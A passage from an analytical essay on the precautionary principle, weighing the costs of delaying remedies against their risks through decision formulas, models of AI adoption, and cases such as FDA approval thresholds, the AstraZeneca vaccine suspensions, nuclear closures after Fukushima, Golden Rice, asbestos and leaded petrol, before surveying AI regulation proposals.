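Even the condition on prudence is enough only for certain utility functions, for small risks, or when the damage has just two possible levels. In other cases, better information may call for more caution or less. Irreversibility can also count against early action. Charles Kolstad pointed out in 1996 that if a society buys pollution-control equipment and then learns that the pollution does little damage, it cannot get its money back. Gollier and Treich later concluded that there is a weak economic basis for the intuition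 behind precaution, which is that more uncertainty should lead people to preserve more flexibility.

These results count against the idea that more uncertainty always calls for more protection, but not against the weak form of the precautionary principle. They concern harmful activities rather than risky remedies.

### The price of waiting

Suppose a remedy would end a disease that kills *h* people a year, but has a probability *p* of causing a disaster that kills *L* people. After *T* years of study, that probability would fall to *q*. If the authorities use the remedy now, they can expect *pL* deaths. If they wait, the disease kills *hT* people and they can then expect *qL* deaths from the remedy. Waiting is better if

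(*p* − *q*)*L* > *hT*.

Suppose the disease kills 1,000 people a year, and two years of study would cut the chance of disaster from 1% to 0.5%. During those two years, the disease would kill 2,000 people. If the disaster would kill 200,000 people, the study would save an expected 1,000 lives, so the authorities should act now. If it would kill a million, the study would save an expected 5,000 and they should wait. The break-even point is 400,000 deaths. Two officials who are equally cautious and accept the same evidence about the disease can therefore reach opposite conclusions because they disagree about how many people the disaster, which has never happened, would kill.

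The formula can also show when to stop studying. Suppose the disaster would kill a million people and every two more years of study would halve the remaining risk.

| Years of study | Chance of disaster | Expected deaths from the remedy | Deaths from the disease while waiting | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1% | 10,000 | 0 | 10,000 |
| 2 | 0.5% | 5,000 | 2,000 | 7,000 |
| 4 | 0.25% | 2,500 | 4,000 | 6,500 |
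| 6 | 0.125% | 1,250 | 6,000 | 7,250 |

Four years is the best of these. The remedy is still somewhat dangerous at that point, but another two years of study would lead to more deaths than it prevented. A regulator who waited until there was no appreciable risk, as the prohibition version of the principle requires, would wait too long.

People who think causing a death is worse than allowing one can multiply the left side of the formula by the weight they give to deaths caused. With a weight of 2, the break-even disaster in the two-year example falls from 400,000 deaths to 200,000.

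### What the formula leaves out

Studying a remedy can show engineers how to make it safer. Often, though, a study only reveals whether the remedy is dangerous, and then it saves lives only if the authorities abandon the remedy and let the disease continue. Suppose the two-year study would catch half of all dangerous flaws, and abandoning the remedy would mean another 30 years of disease, causing 30,000 deaths. The study has a 0.5% chance of finding a real flaw, which adds an expected 150 deaths to the toll of waiting.

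False alarms matter far more. A 10% chance of the study wrongly condemning a safe remedy would add about 2,970 expected deaths. Waiting would then cause about 5,120 expected deaths in total, slightly more than the 5,000 it would prevent if the disaster would kill a million people. A study that is likely to raise false alarms can therefore be worse than no study.

The formula also assumes that the harm continues at the same rate and that the remedy will work as well later as now. An infectious disease may spread while people wait, or evolve resistance. If there were a 0.3% chance each year of a change that made the remedy useless and led to 500,000 extra deaths, a two-year delay would add about 3,000 expected deaths and cancel the whole advantage of waiting. When a species is close to extinction or an ice sheet is close to collapse, irreversible loss may be the main harm from delay. People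 who cite option value as a reason for caution often count only the irreversible effects of acting.

Nobody can put a probability on a danger that nobody has thought of. *Decision Theory with Degree of Membership in the State Space* (2026) quotes a defence of precaution which argues that if most surprises are unpleasant, an analysis of known risks will underestimate the harm from unfamiliar options. The paper adds a weighted state to represent every possibility missing from the list. When the disaster would kill 200,000 people, and counting only the known risks, acting now saves 1,000 more lives than waiting. If the unlisted possibilities have a weight of 1%, they reverse that conclusion only if they would make acting now worse than waiting by about 100,000 deaths. This at least forces people to state how bad they expect the surprises to be. A continuing harm can also bring surprises, but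 usually fewer, because people have had longer to observe it.

Taleb, Read and colleagues (2014) raise a more radical objection in *The Precautionary Principle (with Application to the Genetic Modification of Organisms)*. They argue that ordinary cost-benefit analysis fails where there is a risk of ruin, because some losses may be infinite. If *L* is infinite, waiting is better whenever study lowers the risk at all, however many people die meanwhile, and the authorities can never use the remedy while any risk remains. Taleb and colleagues avoid paralysis by confining the precautionary principle to a few kinds of threat. But some continuing harms might also end in ruin. Both sides of the formula would then be infinite, so the authorities would still have to judge whether ruin was more likely with the remedy or without it.

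### When people learn only by using something

The formula assumes that people can study a remedy without using it. Hanemann (1985), in *Quasi-Option Value*, pointed out that Arrow and Fisher's result relies on the same assumption. He called it "independent learning", meaning that information about the effects of development arrives with time, whether or not anyone develops the land. This assumption is false for many new products. If a drug has a fatal side effect in one patient in 100,000, a trial of 10,000 patients has only about a 10% chance of including a case. Doctors will probably discover the effect only after many more people have taken the drug.

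*How Learning About Harms Impacts the Optimal Rate of Artificial Intelligence Adoption* (Gans, 2024) presents a two-period model in which a regulator chooses how much of the economy adopts AI in the first period. If AI is harmful, the chance of finding out equals the share of the economy that has adopted it. The regulator is therefore certain to discover any harm if the whole economy adopts AI, but cannot discover it if no one does.

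Suppose full adoption brings a benefit of 1 in each period and, if AI is harmful, does damage of 4. The regulator thinks there is a 30% chance that it is harmful. In the first period, adoption has an expected value of −0.2, so a regulator who could learn nothing would refuse. But if people can easily abandon AI, full adoption now means that they will use it in the second period only if it is safe. That is worth an expected 0.7, so the total is 0.5 and the regulator should adopt at once. Without discounting, adoption is worthwhile in this example up to a 40% chance of harm, compared with 25% when there is nothing to learn. (Gans's manuscript prints a minus sign in the general formula for this limit where his own equations give a plus.)

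If people cannot abandon AI once they have adopted it, the regulator should be more careful. With a 20% chance of harm, she would adopt AI across the whole economy if there were nothing to learn, but she does better to start with two-thirds of it. With a 28% chance, she would reject AI if there were nothing to learn, but she does better to adopt it in about 43% of the economy and observe the results. Gans compares this with "lab learning", in which researchers have a fixed chance of discovering the harm whether or not anyone has adopted AI.

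| How people learn | If adoption is reversible | If adoption is irreversible |
|---|---|---|
| By using AI | Adopt more now | Adopt less now if optimistic, more if pessimistic |
| In the lab | No change | Adopt less now if optimistic, no change if pessimistic |

The table shows how the prospect of learning changes first-period adoption. A regulator is optimistic if they think, before learning anything, that the expected benefits of AI exceed the expected damage.

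Gans's argument for early adoption is strongest when a harm appears soon and people can stop it. In his reversible case, nobody suffers more than one period of damage before the regulator acts. The argument is weak when the first clear sign of danger is the disaster itself. Gans accepts that laboratory tests work well for many physical products, but thinks they are likely to miss harms that depend on how people behave, such as the wider effects of a new social media algorithm.

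### When people learn without using it

Acemoglu and Lensman (2024) assume the opposite in *Regulating Transformative Technologies*. In their model, a new technology such as generative AI lets output grow faster but may turn out to have disastrous uses. If the disaster comes, some sectors that have adopted the technology cannot give it up. The chance of discovering the danger in any year does not depend on how many sectors have adopted the technology, so people can wait and become more confident if nothing goes wrong.

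A sector should adopt when the extra output it would gain now exceeds the expected loss from being stuck with the technology after a disaster. The least dangerous sectors therefore adopt first, and the others follow as the estimated chance of disaster falls. In Acemoglu and Lensman's example, the chance that a disaster will ever happen starts at 20%, a disaster would take 20 years on average to arrive, and half the sectors using the technology could not switch back. The estimated chance falls to about 8% after 20 years without a disaster and to about 3% after 40. Full adoption should take about 40 years if the new technology grows 0.6 percentage points a year faster than the old one, and almost 60 years if it grows 1.8 points faster.

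In Acemoglu and Lensman's model, a better technology should take longer to spread because they assume that damage is proportional to the technology's power, so faster growth also means a worse disaster. Faster growth also makes the distant future matter more, so a short delay loses relatively little. But when the possible damage in a sector is smaller than the technology's output there, faster growth leads to more adoption.

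In their example, the old and new technologies also start out equally good, so little is lost by waiting at first. With their figures and the slower growth rate, no sector should adopt the new technology for about 18 years. But if it were 50% better from the start, about 12% of sectors should adopt it immediately. A remedy for a continuing harm is more like this second case, because people die each year it is delayed, starting with the first.

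Gans disagrees with Acemoglu and Lensman mainly about how people discover harm. Acemoglu and Lensman defend their assumption by saying that people can gradually recognise many misuses without widespread adoption. That is plausible for a model's ability to write malicious code, which researchers can test before release, but less so for the effect of AI on schoolchildren. Acemoglu and Lensman use this example to illustrate irreversibility, because once schools rely on language models, it may be impossible to remove them even if they damage learning. Laboratory tests would probably miss that damage, yet using the models widely enough to discover it might make it permanent. Acemoglu and Lensman accept that early adoption in a few sectors could help people learn about harms, and leave such experiments to later work.

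### Costing the two regulatory errors

Since 2013, lobbyists for European industry have promoted an "innovation principle", under which lawmakers must assess how new rules would affect innovation. The OECD reports that some critics say precaution can hold back progress because it ignores the benefits forgone. Kaivanto, in *The Precautionary Principle and the Innovation Principle* (2025), argues that the weak forms of the two principles are compatible, because both require regulators to count all the losses from wrongly restricting a harmless product and from wrongly permitting a harmful one.

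He uses signal detection theory, a method for deciding how strong a signal must be before someone acts on it. The regulator should restrict a product when the evidence is likelier to come from a harmful product than from a harmless one by at least a certain ratio:

(chance it is harmless ÷ chance it is harmful) × (cost of wrongly restricting it ÷ cost of wrongly permitting it).

Suppose a product has a 10% chance of being harmful, and wrongly permitting it would do 90 times as much damage as wrongly restricting it. The odds that it is harmless are 9 to 1, and multiplying them by 1/90 gives a ratio of 0.1. The regulator should restrict the product unless the evidence is more than ten times as likely to come from a harmless product as from a harmful one. When the ratio is so low that hardly any available test result could justify permission, there is no point in waiting for the test before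 restricting the product. Kaivanto interprets the weak precautionary principle as a rule for this situation. When the ratio is so high that hardly any result could justify a restriction, the weak innovation principle applies and the regulator should approve the product without delay. Between these extremes, the regulator should wait and monitor.

Better tests give the regulator more room between restricting everything and restricting nothing. Suppose the test scores of harmless and harmful products each follow a bell curve, and harmful products score one standard deviation higher on average. With the ratio at 0.1, the regulator should restrict about 96% of harmless products. If a better test separated the two groups by three standard deviations, she would restrict about 23% of harmless products and still catch about 99% of harmful ones. If the tests can't tell the groups apart, or people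 no longer trust them, the decision depends only on how likely harm is and how bad each kind of mistake would be. Kaivanto thinks this helps explain why opinions about AI are so polarised.

The same method works for the disease that kills 1,000 people a year. If the disease would last another 30 years without the remedy, wrongly restricting a safe remedy would lead to 30,000 deaths. Wrongly permitting a dangerous one would kill a million people but save 30,000, a net loss of 970,000 lives. If the regulator starts with a 1% chance that the remedy is dangerous, she should restrict it only if the evidence is at least about three times as likely to come from a dangerous remedy as from a safe one. If she ignored the deaths from the disease, she would restrict the remedy on almost any evidence.

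The strong forms of both principles do conflict, because their supporters refuse to trade one kind of loss against another, in effect treating the first as infinite. Kaivanto admits that opposing groups will also dispute the size of finite losses. He is less convincing on option value, which he counts only as a loss from wrongly permitting something harmful. When people can learn only by using a product, a ban also removes the chance to learn, and that should count as a loss from wrongly restricting it.

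### Staged trials

A regulatory sandbox is a supervised trial in which a company can offer a new product to a limited number of people for a limited time. Kaivanto says these trials suit the middle ground because they cap the damage from a wrong decision while the regulator learns about the product. One of his examples is AI Airlock, which the British medicines regulator launched in 2024 to study AI medical devices. Acemoglu and Lensman use "sandbox" differently, for a rule that lets low-risk sectors adopt a technology freely and makes high-risk sectors wait until a fixed date. This rule also limits the damage, but in their model it doesn't speed up learning.

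Small trials also address the main weakness of Gans's argument, that people may have to suffer a harm to discover it. In Project Syndicate's *The Right Way to Regulate AI*, he accepts that AI's harms may be hard to reverse. He calls for more small-scale experiments, instead of a pause, to find those harms while people can still limit the damage.

Suppose the authorities give the remedy to 10% of patients for two years, and the worst possible disaster during this trial would kill 100,000 people instead of a million. Over the two years, 1,800 untreated patients die, and the trial adds 1,000 expected deaths. If the authorities learn enough from it to cut the later risk of disaster to 0.1%, full use afterwards adds another 1,000. The total is 3,800 expected deaths, compared with 7,000 for two years of study without use and 10,000 for using the remedy at once.

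Almost all of this advantage depends on containing the disaster. If even a small trial could cause the whole disaster, the expected total would be at least 11,800, which is worse than immediate use. A drug trial can usually contain the harm, because a side effect affects only the patients who take the drug, but a trial of microbes that can spread beyond the site may not.

Kaivanto doubts that sandboxes can work for general-purpose AI models. A regulator can list what might go wrong when a hospital uses a model to read scans, but she cannot list every use of a general-purpose model, so she cannot estimate the costs that his method needs. He therefore recommends sandboxes only for particular applications. A staged release of a general-purpose model could still reveal some harms early, but a few thousand supervised users may not try what a malicious user would. And if the developer publishes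 the model's weights, the numbers needed to run it, nobody can recall them.

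## Cases from medicine, energy, food and chemicals

Drug regulators have relied on staged trials of new drugs for decades. They can err by approving a drug that does not work, or by rejecting or delaying one that does.

### Drug approval

In the United States, a company normally has to show in randomised trials that its drug works before the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) will approve it. By convention, a trial succeeds only if an ineffective drug would have had at most a 2.5% chance of producing results as good. The same threshold applies to drugs for mild complaints and for fatal cancers.

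Montazerhodjat and Lo (2015), in *Is the FDA Too Conservative or Too Aggressive?*, calculated what the threshold would be if it depended on the severity of the disease. They scored severity from 0 to 1. For each disease, they added the American deaths in 2010 to the years of healthy life lost to disability, and divided the total by the number of people who had the disease or died of it. They put the harm from taking an ineffective drug at 0.07 per patient, using similar data on the adverse effects of medical treatment. They then looked for the threshold and trial size that would minimize expected harm. They counted both the harm to patients who take a bad drug during the trial and the delay that a larger trial causes everyone else.

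| Disease | Severity | Best threshold | Patients in each half of the trial |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pancreatic cancer | 0.71 | 27.9% | 1,027 |
| Cirrhosis of the liver | 0.49 | 16.6% | 1,300 |
| Hypertensive heart disease | 0.27 | 8.1% | 1,633 |
| HIV/AIDS | 0.10 | 2.8% | 2,087 |
| Prostate cancer | 0.05 | 1.2% | 2,414 |

For pancreatic cancer, rejecting a good drug does about ten times as much harm as approving a bad one (0.71 against 0.07), so the FDA should accept a much higher chance of false approval than the usual 2.5%. For prostate cancer, 2.5% is too high. The published version of *Is the FDA too conservative or too aggressive?* (Isakov, Lo and Montazerhodjat, 2019) puts the right chance at 23.9% to 27.8% for pancreatic cancer and 1.2% to 1.5% for prostate cancer.

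Two assumptions in the 2015 paper raise its threshold for pancreatic cancer. Montazerhodjat and Lo assume that half of the drugs tested work. They also count the whole burden of the disease as the harm from rejecting a drug that works, as if the drug would cure everyone, although the drug in their model has only a small effect. If the drug removed a tenth of the burden instead, the best threshold for a trial of the same size would fall from about 28% to about 8%. If the drug also had only a 10% chance of working, the threshold would be about 1.5%, which is stricter than the present one. A 10% chance is pessimistic for a drug that has reached its final trials, but a modest benefit is normal for pancreatic cancer. There is probably still a case for a looser threshold, but it is much weaker than the 28% figure suggests.

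A looser threshold would also change which drugs companies test. An ineffective drug has about a 1 in 1,600 chance of passing two independent trials at the 2.5% level. If approval were worth $100 billion, that chance would be worth about $62 million, which may be more than the trials cost. *Incentive-Theoretic Bayesian Inference for Collaborative Science* (2023) accordingly finds the usual standard too strict for some drugs but too lax for the most profitable ones. With a single trial at a 28% threshold, an ineffective drug's chance of passing would be worth the same $62 million if approval were worth only about $220 million. Companies would then test many more ineffective drugs, and the assumption that half of the drugs tested work would become less realistic.

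The FDA is also more flexible than the 2.5% rule suggests. *Principal-Agent Hypothesis Testing* (2022) describes its accelerated approvals, which rely on weaker evidence, such as a biological marker in place of the outcome patients care about. The company can sell the drug while the evidence accumulates. The FDA approved the Alzheimer's drug aducanumab this way in 2021, after one trial with a statistically significant result and one without. The manufacturer discontinued it in 2024.

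### The AstraZeneca suspensions

On 15 March 2021, Germany, France and Italy suspended AstraZeneca's COVID-19 vaccine during a wave of infections. Doctors had reported a few dozen cases of blood clots among about 5 million vaccinated people in Europe. The next day, Emer Cooke, head of the European Medicines Agency, said there was no indication that the vaccine had caused the clots, which seemed no more common overall among vaccinated people than in the general population (Fortune, 2021).

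Cooke's comparison could not rule out an increase in a rare kind of clot, because a few extra cases would not show up in the total. German regulators had counted seven cases of an unusual clot in the brain among 1.6 million vaccinated people, when they would have expected about one. Germany therefore had some evidence for its decision, but Italy seems to have had less. The Spectator Australia quotes Nicola Magrini, the head of the Italian medicines agency, as calling Italy's suspension a political choice that followed the decisions of Germany and France.

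Faranda, Alberti and colleagues (2021), in *Interrupting vaccination policies can greatly spread SARS-CoV-2 and enhance mortality from COVID-19*, compared the deaths from stopping vaccination with the deaths from continuing it. They used a standard epidemic model, which divides people into susceptible, incubating, infectious and recovered. They ran it 1,000 times for each policy, with either 100,000 vaccinations a day or none over 500 days. In the model, a complete halt led to about 9,000 extra deaths from COVID-19 in Italy and 1,200 in France. They assumed 6 cases of clots per million vaccinations, all caused by the vaccine and all fatal, which comes to at most 300 deaths among the 50 million people vaccinated in each country.

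Faranda and colleagues concluded that halting vaccination would cause at least ten times as many deaths as the clots. Under their worst assumption, this still holds for Italy, but the ratio for France is only four. That assumption was also less far-fetched than they thought. In April, the European Medicines Agency concluded that the vaccine could cause a very rare combination of clots and low platelets. British regulators eventually recorded about 80 deaths from it after some 25 million first doses. That is about 3 per million, half the rate that Faranda and colleagues had called unrealistic.

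A more serious problem is that these totals are for a complete halt, while the three governments resumed vaccination after four days. Faranda and colleagues also modelled shorter interruptions and found that even vaccinating at double speed afterwards recovered only about half of the loss, because people infected during the pause had already infected others. But they ignored the other available vaccines and applied one death rate to all ages. The clots mainly affected younger people, while COVID-19 mainly killed older ones. France soon limited the vaccine to people aged 55 and over, and Germany to those aged 60 and over. These limits kept most of the benefit and removed much of the risk, but their effect can't be estimated using a model without age groups.

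The pause itself could have prevented very few deaths from clots. At 100,000 vaccinations a day, a four-day pause would have postponed 400,000 injections, which would have led to one or two deaths at the British rate. Officials' need for time to investigate is a better argument for the pause, though Britain kept vaccinating and its regulators identified the clotting disorder at about the same time as the rest of Europe, from cases among people who had received the vaccine.

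Omission bias and fear of blame may both have played a part. Italian prosecutors were investigating health workers for manslaughter after people they had vaccinated died of clots. An official was unlikely to be prosecuted because someone caught COVID-19 while waiting for a vaccination appointment. Some people defended the pause as a way of keeping public trust, but the European Medicines Agency feared it would damage that trust. Faranda and colleagues thought their figures might be too low because they left out people who would refuse vaccination after the pause.

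### Nuclear closures after Fukushima

In March 2011 an earthquake and tsunami knocked out the cooling systems at the Fukushima Daiichi power station in Japan, and three reactors melted down. Over the next 14 months the country's other reactors also shut down, and power companies burned fossil fuels instead. Most of those reactors stayed shut for years while officials considered whether they could withstand a similar disaster.

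Neidell, Uchida and Veronesi (2019), in *Be Cautious with the Precautionary Principle*, found that when electricity prices rose as a result, people used less electricity and more of them died in very cold weather. They concluded that the higher prices had caused more deaths than the accident. In a research brief, Neidell and colleagues attributed an estimated 1,232 deaths to the evacuation and a projected 130 to radiation. If their results hold for the whole of Japan, they write, deaths from higher prices probably exceeded that total within four years. That implies more than about 340 deaths a year.

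The closures could only prevent future accidents, so the comparison with Fukushima does not show that they were a mistake. On these figures, and counting only deaths, the closures were worthwhile if Japan would otherwise have had another Fukushima at least every four years. Hardly anyone believed the danger was that high. But the calculation leaves out the land that people had to abandon and the many thousands who could not go home. It also leaves out the option of keeping the reactors shut and subsidising heating for people who could not afford it.

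About 90% of the deaths that Neidell and colleagues attribute to the accident came from the evacuation, which was also a precaution. Moving frail patients out of hospitals and nursing homes in a hurry was especially dangerous. A slower evacuation might have saved lives, even if it exposed them to somewhat more radiation.

Germany closed 8 of its 17 reactors in 2011 and planned to close the rest by 2022, though the last three ran until April 2023. Jarvis, Deschenes and Jha (2022), in *The Private and External Costs of Germany’s Nuclear Phase-Out*, used hourly records from power stations to estimate how each would have run if the reactors had stayed open. They put the cost of the closures at €3 billion to €8 billion a year, mostly from deaths caused by fossil fuel air pollution. Marginal Revolution's *Nuclear Energy Saves Lives* (2020) quotes their earlier working paper, which put the cost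 higher, at about $12 billion a year. Over 70% of that cost came from 1,100 extra deaths a year, so they valued each death at more than $7.6 million.

Jarvis and colleagues say that policymakers would have to considerably overestimate the risk or cost of an accident to think the closures worthwhile. A rough calculation supports them. If a major accident would cost €200 billion, the closures would be worth their cost only if the reactors would otherwise have had a 1.5% to 4% chance of one each year. By 2011, two accidents on that scale had occurred, Chernobyl and Fukushima, in about 14,500 reactor-years. At that rate, 17 reactors would have about a 0.2% chance each year. Two accidents are very few to base an estimate on, but the true rate would have to be at least six times higher to change the conclusion.

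The main doubt about the German estimate is whether other policies would have stayed the same. If the promise to give up nuclear power helped win support for wind and solar, a Germany that kept its reactors might have built less of both and burned some of the coal anyway. The closures would then have caused fewer deaths than estimated. But that doesn't explain why Germany closed its reactors before its coal-fired power stations, which were already killing people.

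### Golden Rice

Children who eat little besides rice often lack vitamin A. The World Health Organization has estimated that the deficiency blinds 250,000 to 500,000 children a year and that half of them die within a year of losing their sight. In 2000, scientists announced that they had modified rice to produce beta-carotene, which the body turns into vitamin A. Nobody had found evidence that the rice was harmful to eat, but opponents feared that it would cross with other varieties or have unforeseen effects on health, and that accepting it would open the way to other modified crops.

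In 2021 the Philippines became the first country to let farmers grow Golden Rice commercially. A Philippine appeal court revoked the permit in April 2024 because scientists disagreed about whether the rice was safe.

Wesseler and Zilberman (2016) blame misguided regulation for the loss of millions of healthy life years. The paper defends their 2014 article, which applied the idea of option value to the delay of Golden Rice in India. They calculated that the Indian government would have had to believe the rice would do at least $199 million of damage a year to justify a decade of delay, and estimated that the delay led to the loss of about 1.4 million life years. The $199 million is not an estimate of any real danger, because they inferred it from the delay itself. They treated it as a measure of the opposition's power.

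That inference is valid only if the government held the rice back. In 2016 Glenn Davis Stone and Dominic Glover argued that Golden Rice was late mainly because it was not ready. The first version contained too little beta-carotene to be of much use, and breeders did not have a much richer one until 2005. They then had to cross it with the varieties that farmers grow, and the resulting rice yielded less than ordinary rice in Philippine trials. The developers did not apply for approval in the Philippines until 2017.

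Regulation may have slowed the breeding too. Developers need permission for each field trial, and they have to choose one genetic version early because taking several through approval is expensive. The version they chose grew badly, and they had to start again with another. This makes it hard to separate regulatory delay from technical delay, so Wesseler and Zilberman's figure is better read as the loss from not having the rice than as the loss from regulation. If regulation caused only three of the ten years' delay, the loss on their figures would still be about 420,000 life years. Even that would depend on how many families chose to eat yellow rice and how many of their children could have got vitamin A from capsules instead.

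### Asbestos and leaded petrol

Supporters of precaution have their own cases, in which officials waited for proof while people fell ill. Many come from two reports by the European Environment Agency, an EU body. The first, published in 2001, examined whether people could have acted sooner on a selection of hazards going back to 1896. The second is *Late lessons from early warnings* (2013).

Asbestos was one of the hazards in the first report. A British factory inspector warned about asbestos dust in 1898. In 1930 government doctors reported that about a quarter of the asbestos workers they had examined had scarred lungs, and Britain introduced dust controls in some factories the following year. Researchers linked asbestos to lung cancer in 1955 and to mesothelioma, a cancer of the lining of the lungs, in 1960. Britain did not ban the last type of asbestos until 1999.

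According to a Dutch estimate, the Netherlands could have prevented about 34,000 cases of disease by banning asbestos in 1965 instead of 1993. The estimate compares the cases expected with each ban, and assumes that builders would have had safer materials in 1965. But by then the evidence was strong enough to justify a ban as ordinary prevention. Precaution would have made more difference earlier in the century, when inspectors could see that workers were falling ill but could not say how much dust was dangerous.

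The agency's 2013 report has a chapter on leaded petrol by Herbert Needleman and David Gee. In the 1920s oil companies began adding a lead compound to petrol to make engines run smoothly. Lead was already known to be poisonous, and in 1924 five workers died from the compound at a refinery in New Jersey. It was uncertain whether small amounts from exhaust pipes would harm the public. In 1926 an American government committee found no good reason for a ban and asked for more research. Most of that research was then left to the industry for about 40 years. The United States banned leaded petrol for road vehicles in 1996.

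Michael McFarland and two colleagues estimated in 2022 that childhood exposure to lead, much of it from petrol, had lowered the IQ of Americans alive in 2015 by about 824 million points in total, or 2.6 each on average. They combined data on blood tests and petrol sales with earlier findings on how lead affects children's IQ scores. The total is uncertain because some of the lead came from paint and pipes, and the earlier findings come from observational studies rather than experiments. But it would have to be a very large overestimate for adding lead to petrol to seem worthwhile, because the benefit was smoother and more efficient engines, which could be achieved in other ways.

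The European Environment Agency's *More or less precaution?* attributes resistance to precaution partly to businesses worried about short-term costs and partly to scientists who wait for very strong evidence before accepting that something is harmful. Both contributed to the resistance over lead. But someone could accept everything the agency says about lead and asbestos and still object to suspending a vaccine, because a vaccine is a risky remedy rather than a harmful activity.

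### How many false alarms were false

Critics of precaution say that regulators also spend money and forgo benefits because of dangers that turn out not to exist. In *The precautionary principle and false alarms*, another chapter of the 2013 report, Hansen and Tickner searched the literature and interviewed experts, and found 88 supposed false alarms. Only four met their criteria, which were that regulators had acted on the suspected risk and that later evidence showed with "high confidence" (at least 67%) that the risk did not exist.

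About a third of the 88 cases were real risks. Acid rain, for example, damaged high-altitude spruce forests in the eastern United States, though some writers had dismissed it. In another third, the science was still unsettled. The rest included alarms that no regulator had acted on, such as the claim that the measles, mumps and rubella vaccine causes autism. They also included risk trade-offs, and cases in which critics had disproved one danger and ignored others.

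The four false alarms were all American.

- In 1971 the Department of Agriculture had farmers plant extra maize because it expected a severe return of a crop disease, which did far less damage than the year before.
- In 1976 the government set out to vaccinate the whole population against a swine flu epidemic that never came.
- In 1977 the government required a cancer warning on the sweetener saccharin, which causes bladder cancer in rats but apparently not in people.
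- From the late 1960s until the 1980s, the FDA approved no new uses of radiation to kill germs in food, although reviews later found irradiated food safe for consumers.

The swine flu programme shows that precaution can mean hurrying a remedy into use. One adviser suggested making the vaccine and storing it until signs of an epidemic were clearer. Others thought that distributing it would then take too long, as it had in 1957. About 40 million people were vaccinated before officials stopped the programme because of a rare nerve disease. The disease affected about one in 100,000 to 200,000 of those vaccinated and fewer than one in a million of everyone else. Hansen and Tickner think the decision to vaccinate was reasonable given what scientists knew at the time. It may have been, but storing the vaccine would have let officials decide later whether to use it.

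Food irradiation is the only one of the four cases in which caution delayed a remedy for a continuing harm. Food poisoning was costing the United States up to $5.3 billion a year. Hansen and Tickner say the delay had little effect because better hygiene could achieve the same result, but people continued to fall ill, so hygiene evidently did not fully achieve it.

Hansen and Tickner's count doesn't establish their conclusion that false alarms are rare compared with missed harms, because the count depends on how they treat the unsettled cases. The settled cases include about 29 real risks and 4 false alarms. If all 29 or so unsettled cases proved harmless and had led to regulation, false alarms would slightly outnumber real risks. They class mobile phones as unsettled, and a 2024 review for the World Health Organization later concluded that phones probably do not cause brain cancer.

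Hansen and Tickner's definition of a false alarm also leaves out the cases that matter most for continuing harm. AstraZeneca's vaccine did cause clots and reactors have melted down, so neither the vaccine suspensions nor the nuclear closures would count as false alarms. Hansen and Tickner also set risk trade-offs aside as a different problem from excessive precaution, though the difference hardly matters to a patient who cannot get the remedy.

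### What the two lists leave out

Neither list shows how often precaution goes wrong, because their compilers chose cases whose outcomes they already knew. In the earlier screening example, the agency with a strict standard of proof missed 40 harmful chemicals and wrongly restricted 45 harmless ones. Someone with accurate facts about only the 40 would conclude that the agency should be more cautious, while accurate facts about only the 45 would lead to the opposite conclusion.

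Hansen and Tickner write that every case in the agency's 2001 report was a missed harm. Its editors had invited industry to submit examples of unnecessary precaution but found none of them suitable. The 2013 report is more varied. According to PreventionWeb, five of its histories show the benefits of responding quickly to a warning. Hansen and Tickner's 88 cases are skewed the other way, because most came from a few books and articles by critics of regulation. The finding that most of the 88 were not false alarms therefore shows that these critics were often wrong, but it does not establish that regulators were usually right.

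Regulators' mistakes are also easier to discover when they allow a harmful product than when they ban a harmless one. The harmful product eventually produces patients whom doctors can count, whereas people stop using the banned one and may never learn that it was safe. Nobody can name the people who would have lived if a drug had arrived sooner, so researchers have to estimate their number with models like those of Faranda and colleagues. This makes excessive caution look rarer than it is. But successful precautions are hard to see too, because nobody can identify the people who would otherwise have fallen ill. A fairer test would list every warning made in some past year, regardless of how it turned out, and trace what happened after each.

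Even without such a test, the cases are evidence against a general presumption for or against new remedies. Officials neglected people who were already suffering both when they resisted precaution, by letting asbestos factories carry on, and when they applied it, by replacing reactors with coal. The German closures best support the argument that precaution can leave the greater harm in place, because the deaths from coal smoke were predictable when the government decided. Golden Rice supports it least, because nobody has shown how much regulation delayed the crop.

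Officials also did better when they looked for a third choice. In the 1970s, American regulators considered banning nitrites in cured meat because they can form cancer-causing compounds in the body. But nitrites also prevent botulism, an often fatal kind of food poisoning. According to Hansen and Tickner, in 1978 regulators instead required producers to use less nitrite and add vitamin C or a similar substance, which stops the dangerous compounds from forming. The nitrite left in cured meat fell by about four-fifths over the next 20 years, and the meat was still protected against botulism.

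## How precaution enters AI rules and proposals

Legislators who want to regulate frontier AI have less evidence than the officials who dealt with asbestos or leaded petrol, because the outcome that worries them most, people losing control of AI, has not happened on a large scale. A rule's effect therefore depends heavily on how much evidence it requires before a company has to act, and on who has to produce that evidence.

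The mildest rules concern disclosure and audits. California's SB 53 (2025) and New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect in January 2027, make large developers publish their safety plans. In September 2026 President Trump and six technology companies signed a voluntary White House accord on internal controls (Mascellino, 2026, *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*). The European Union's AI Act (2024) goes further by requiring companies to assess and reduce the risks of their most capable general-purpose models. The *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (Samwald, Bengio and colleagues, 2025) sets out how companies can meet those duties.

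Other people want stricter rules. Dario Amodei, the chief executive of the AI company Anthropic, argued for slower development in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026) and outlined legislation in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026). In October 2025, the Future of Life Institute, an American non-profit organisation, published the Statement on Superintelligence, which proposes a ban on superintelligence, meaning AI that far surpasses people at almost every mental task. ControlAI's *Artificial Superintelligence Security Bill*, which a British MP introduced in September 2026, would also ban it.

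| | Threat | Evidence needed to act | Remedy | Who has to show what |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SB 53 and the RAISE Act | Catastrophes above a set size | None for publishing a plan; an incident for reporting one | Publish a safety plan, follow it and report incidents | The state must show that a developer broke the rules |
| White House accord | Cyberattacks, biological and chemical threats, unintended hacking | A fault that internal or outside checks reveal | Monitor models and fix faults | An outside auditor checks that the controls work |
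| EU Code of Practice | Risks to society at large, such as loss of control | The company's own assessment, including forecasts | Go ahead only if the risk is acceptable | The company must justify going ahead |
| Amodei's proposals | Loss of control and misuse | A model passes a capability threshold | Block training or release until safety catches up | The company must show that the model is safe enough |
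| Statement on Superintelligence | Superintelligence that people cannot control | None beyond the attempt to build it | Ban | Supporters of superintelligence must win over scientists and the public |
| UK bill | AI that could overpower the British state | Improvement in listed skills | Criminal ban | No proof of benefit or safety lifts the ban |

The American laws and the accord are weak forms of the precautionary principle. The people behind them did not wait for proof of catastrophe, but they settled for modest remedies. The last four rows have the structure of the strong form because someone has to make a case before development can go ahead, though that case is far harder to make in some than in others.

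### Disclosure and audits

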